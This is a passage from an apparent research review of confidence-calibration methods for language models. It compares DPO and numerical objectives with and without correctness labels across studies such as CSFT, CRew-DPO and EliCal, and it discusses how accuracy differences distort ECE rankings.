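*CALM* comes closer to separating the effect of the loss from that of the labels. It trains models with SFT and with DPO on the answers they give most consistently across languages, then repeats both after removing examples whose preferred answer is factually wrong. With this filtering, DPO on Llama 3 matched SFT or beat it by up to 0.5 percentage points on each of five tests. On Mistral, DPO was 0.2 to 1.5 points better on four tests and 5.1 points worse on the fifth. Filtering also leaves fewer training examples, so the labelled and unlabelled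 runs differ in the amount of training data as well as its quality.

*CALM* measures accuracy. The comparisons of DPO with and without labels in factuality tuning and self-consistency preference optimisation also measure accuracy, so none of this work shows how labels affect calibration.

### A four-way test

A cleaner design would train the same starting model with DPO and with a numerical objective, each with and without labels. The invented figures in the following table show two possible outcomes with the same label-free results.

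| Training | ECE without labels | ECE with labels, Case A | ECE with labels, Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Numerical objective | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In Case A, the numerical objective's ECE is lower than DPO's by 0.06 without labels and by 0.08 with them, so the pairwise loss is a disadvantage with either signal. Labels also reduce ECE by 0.07 for DPO and by 0.09 for the numerical objective.

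In Case B, the difference between the objectives almost disappears when labels are available. DPO can learn a good level of confidence from good pairs, but it performs poorly with the stand-in signal. The researcher should look for a better signal or a better way to build pairs before giving up on DPO.

A study without labelled runs would report 0.20 and 0.14 in both cases, so its results could not show which case holds. Someone with no labels could still reasonably choose the numerical method, because it has the lower error in the only setting available to them. But the study would not justify a general claim that DPO cannot calibrate a model.

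Giving labels only to DPO would be misleading in a different way. In Case A, labelled DPO has an ECE of 0.13 and the unlabelled numerical method has 0.14. DPO would seem slightly better, even though the numerical method does better whenever both have the same information.

For the test to work, the four runs need the same questions, sampled answers and tuning effort. The two label-free runs also need the same signal, which could be self-consistency, for example. The numerical method would use self-consistency as its target, and DPO would prefer whichever of two confidence figures is closer to it. The labelled runs would replace self-consistency with the share of sampled answers that are correct.

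Labels don't guarantee good pairs, as the empty strings in Xie and colleagues' labelled DPO run show. A fair test should use rejected figures both above and below the target, since DPO did well with such pairs in LOVEC.

Researchers should also try more than one stand-in signal and look for the setup in which each works best, as Zollo and colleagues did when they tested base-model probabilities with and without the reasoning.

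### Labels inside self-training methods

A self-training method may still use correctness labels. Researchers often call a method self-training because the model produces its own training examples, but they may use an answer key to decide how to use those examples.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, score a mathematical solution by the average probability of the tokens in its final answer. Their training method, CRew-DPO, aims to improve this score as a judge of solutions. Their introduction describes it as working "without requiring external annotations", but the procedure starts from questions with gold answers:

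1. The model writes several solutions to each question.
2. Solutions that match the gold answer go into the chosen group, and the others go into the rejected group.
3. The researchers form all possible pairs of a right and a wrong solution.
4. They keep the pairs with the largest differences in confidence and train on them with DPO.

CRew-DPO uses confidence to select pairs, but it uses correctness to decide which solution in each pair the model should prefer. Suppose a wrong solution has a confidence of 0.97 and a right one has 0.60. CRew-DPO can only use the right solution as the chosen output. A label-free version that preferred the solution with higher confidence would train the model to prefer the wrong one.

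On RewardMATH, which tests whether a model can pick the one correct solution out of ten, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct improved from 27.1% to 36.0% after one round of CRew-DPO and to 38.7% after two. Du and colleagues also trained a conventional reward model on the first round's data, and it scored 6.8%, worse than random choice. Since both methods used the same labelled data, labels alone do not explain CRew-DPO's result. But because CRew-DPO did use labels, its result is not evidence that a model can improve its confidence without an answer key.

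CSFT uses labels less visibly. Jang and colleagues sample ten answers per question and call their training target "self-confidence". They describe it as self-derived and based on consistency, but their formula counts how many of the ten answers match the gold answer. The labels therefore correct repeated errors that self-consistency cannot detect. For example, if a model names the Seine as France's longest river nine times and the Loire, the correct answer, once, its self-consistency for the Seine is 90%, but CSFT's target is 10%.

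For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, CSFT reduced ECE from 0.207 to 0.057 and raised AUROC from 0.51 to 0.81. When Jang and colleagues assigned the confidence targets at random as a control, ECE was roughly 0.11, about 0.05 higher than with the correct targets but still only about half its original level. Training that lowers an overconfident model's confidence can reduce ECE even if that confidence carries no information about individual answers. It would therefore be useful to add a run with random targets to the four-way test and to report AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

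Labels can also be used to choose settings, as with Prasad and colleagues' vote threshold and checkpoints. The choice of checkpoint matters especially when training eventually damages the model, because a majority-vote reward can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall.

This use of labels is much lighter than training on a full answer key and may be sensible. It becomes a problem when researchers present the result as what a user with no labels would get, or when they tune the new method with labels but leave the baseline at its default settings. They could instead choose the settings for both methods on one labelled dataset and test them unchanged on others.

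### How much labels improve calibration

Kong and colleagues compared methods that use labels with methods that don't on three post-trained models. They adjusted the models' confidence figures without any retraining. MMLU-Redux is a hand-checked subset of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. The table gives ECE.

| Model and dataset | Untreated | Temperature scaling (labels) | Isotonic regression (labels) | Luo and colleagues (no labels) | Kong and colleagues (no labels) |
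|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

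For Llama on MMLU-Redux, Luo and colleagues' label-free method came close to temperature scaling with labels, while Kong and colleagues' method removed only about half of the error. For Ministral, Kong and colleagues' method beat temperature scaling on both datasets. Across the six comparisons, it had the lower ECE in three.

But temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it may not make full use of the labels. Isotonic regression used the same labels and beat Kong and colleagues' method in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Ministral on MMLU-Redux, where the label-free method had a lower ECE than all four labelled methods they tried. One possible reason is that the labelled methods learned from 1,531 questions in the original MMLU, which includes the kinds of faulty question that MMLU-Redux leaves out. Even in this exception, temperature scaling and the label-free method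 had almost identical Brier scores (0.1476 and 0.1475).

Kong and colleagues also ran a control with a reference model that gave every option the same probability. With the options in random order, this reference is calibrated but contains no information about the questions. Using it reduced Llama's ECE on MMLU-Redux only from 0.253 to 0.245, so most of the improvement with a real base model depended on information from that model.

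Because the guarantee for their correction depends on the reference, Kong and colleagues estimated how many labelled questions are needed to show that the base model has a lower ECE than its post-trained version. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each size and found the smallest size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of the draws. This size averaged below 200 questions in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Ministral on CommonsenseQA it averaged 750, because the two versions had similar errors (0.135 and 0.169).

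This check requires few labels, but it shows only that the base model is the better calibrated of the two, and it doesn't predict how well the correction will work. On MMLU-Redux, the check needed only about 50 labels for Llama, whose base model had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.021. Yet Llama had the largest error after correction. Kong and colleagues attribute this to its base model giving low confidence unusually often, which made it a less informative reference.

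Someone with 200 labels could also use them to fit a temperature. A fair comparison would therefore give every method the same number of labels, including those used to check a reference or choose settings. *SupportCal* (2026), a newer label-free method, had a lower ECE than Luo and colleagues' method on all twelve models tested on medical exam questions. On mathematics questions, it reduced the average ECE from 0.078 to 0.057. These results are good evidence of progress among label-free methods, but comparisons between such methods cannot show how much a few labels would add.

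A small number of labels can add a lot when a model has already learned from unlabelled data. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested EliCal, which trains a small addition to the model to predict, before the model answers, how likely it is to be right. The addition first learns to predict the model's self-consistency on about 560,000 questions, then the share of its answers that are right on a much smaller labelled set. Both stages use squared error.

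The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, averaged over five familiar datasets and five datasets outside the training mix.

| Training signal | Labelled questions | Familiar datasets | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Self-consistency, then labels | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Labels only | 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
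| Self-consistency, then labels | 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached 98% of the AUROC that labels-only training achieved with 560,000. That percentage slightly overstates EliCal's performance, because random ranking already scores 0.50. On familiar datasets, EliCal achieved 95% of labels-only training's gain over random ranking, which is still an excellent result with less than 0.2% of the labels.

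The labels helped most where self-consistency predicted correctness poorly. They raised AUROC from 0.544 to 0.821 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but only from 0.862 to 0.875 on TriviaQA. Ni and colleagues also found that EliCal did better than labels-only training on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, even when both used all the labels. It therefore seems that self-consistency provides something that transfers to a new question format, and that labels correct it where it fails.

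These results measure ranking rather than calibration, and they come from a numerical objective. They fill only one row of the four-way test, with one run that uses labels and one that doesn't. The DPO row can't be inferred from them, because training on pairs might use the same 1,000 labels more or less effectively.

### When accuracy differs

Even a four-way test can give the wrong impression if training changes how often the models are right. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, explain this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If its accuracy $a$ is below $q$, then

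$$\text{ECE} = q - a.$$

If two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, and their Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.17. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found that the more accurate model tended to have the lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.67 between differences in accuracy and differences in ECE.

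In the CSFT study, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE on MATH-500 fell from 0.473 to 0.178 while its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.6%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, higher accuracy accounts for 0.154 of the 0.295 reduction, or about half, and lower stated confidence accounts for the rest. Both changes are useful, but only the second changes how the model expresses confidence.

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy:

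- **Matching questions.** Compare two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong. In their experiments, this typically kept 78% of the questions.
- **Matching accuracy.** Give more weight to the more accurate model's wrong answers and less to its right ones, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's.
- **Matching answers.** Have both models state their confidence in the same set of candidate answers, including answers they did not write.

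Matching two models' accuracy can reverse their calibration ranking. Suppose Model X is right 80% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while Model Y is right 60% of the time and always states 80%. X has the lower ECE, 0.15 against 0.20. Weighting X's right answers by 0.75 and its wrong answers by 2 lowers its accuracy to 60%, but raises its ECE to 0.35, so Y now ranks higher. Yang and colleagues found such reversals common with both ECE and the Brier score, and with several ways of measuring confidence.

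This adjustment also introduces a bias. If X always stated 80%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but after the same reweighting its ECE would be 0.20. The reweighting would penalise X for confidence that correctly reflects its higher accuracy than Y. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's stated confidence needs the ordinary ECE, because the model will be used at its actual accuracy. The adjusted ECE is more useful for explaining why two models' calibration errors differ.

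Having both models judge the same answers avoids this problem, because whether an answer is true does not depend on which model judges it. But this tests how well a model evaluates answers it is given, which may differ from how well it states confidence in its own. Models may also favour answers they wrote themselves.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use a similar control in their tests on fixed texts, so differences in the accuracy of the texts cannot explain DPO's advantage over SFT there. Accuracy also cannot explain why SFT had a much lower ECE than DPO in Xie and colleagues' labelled comparison, because the two methods were less than a percentage point apart in accuracy.
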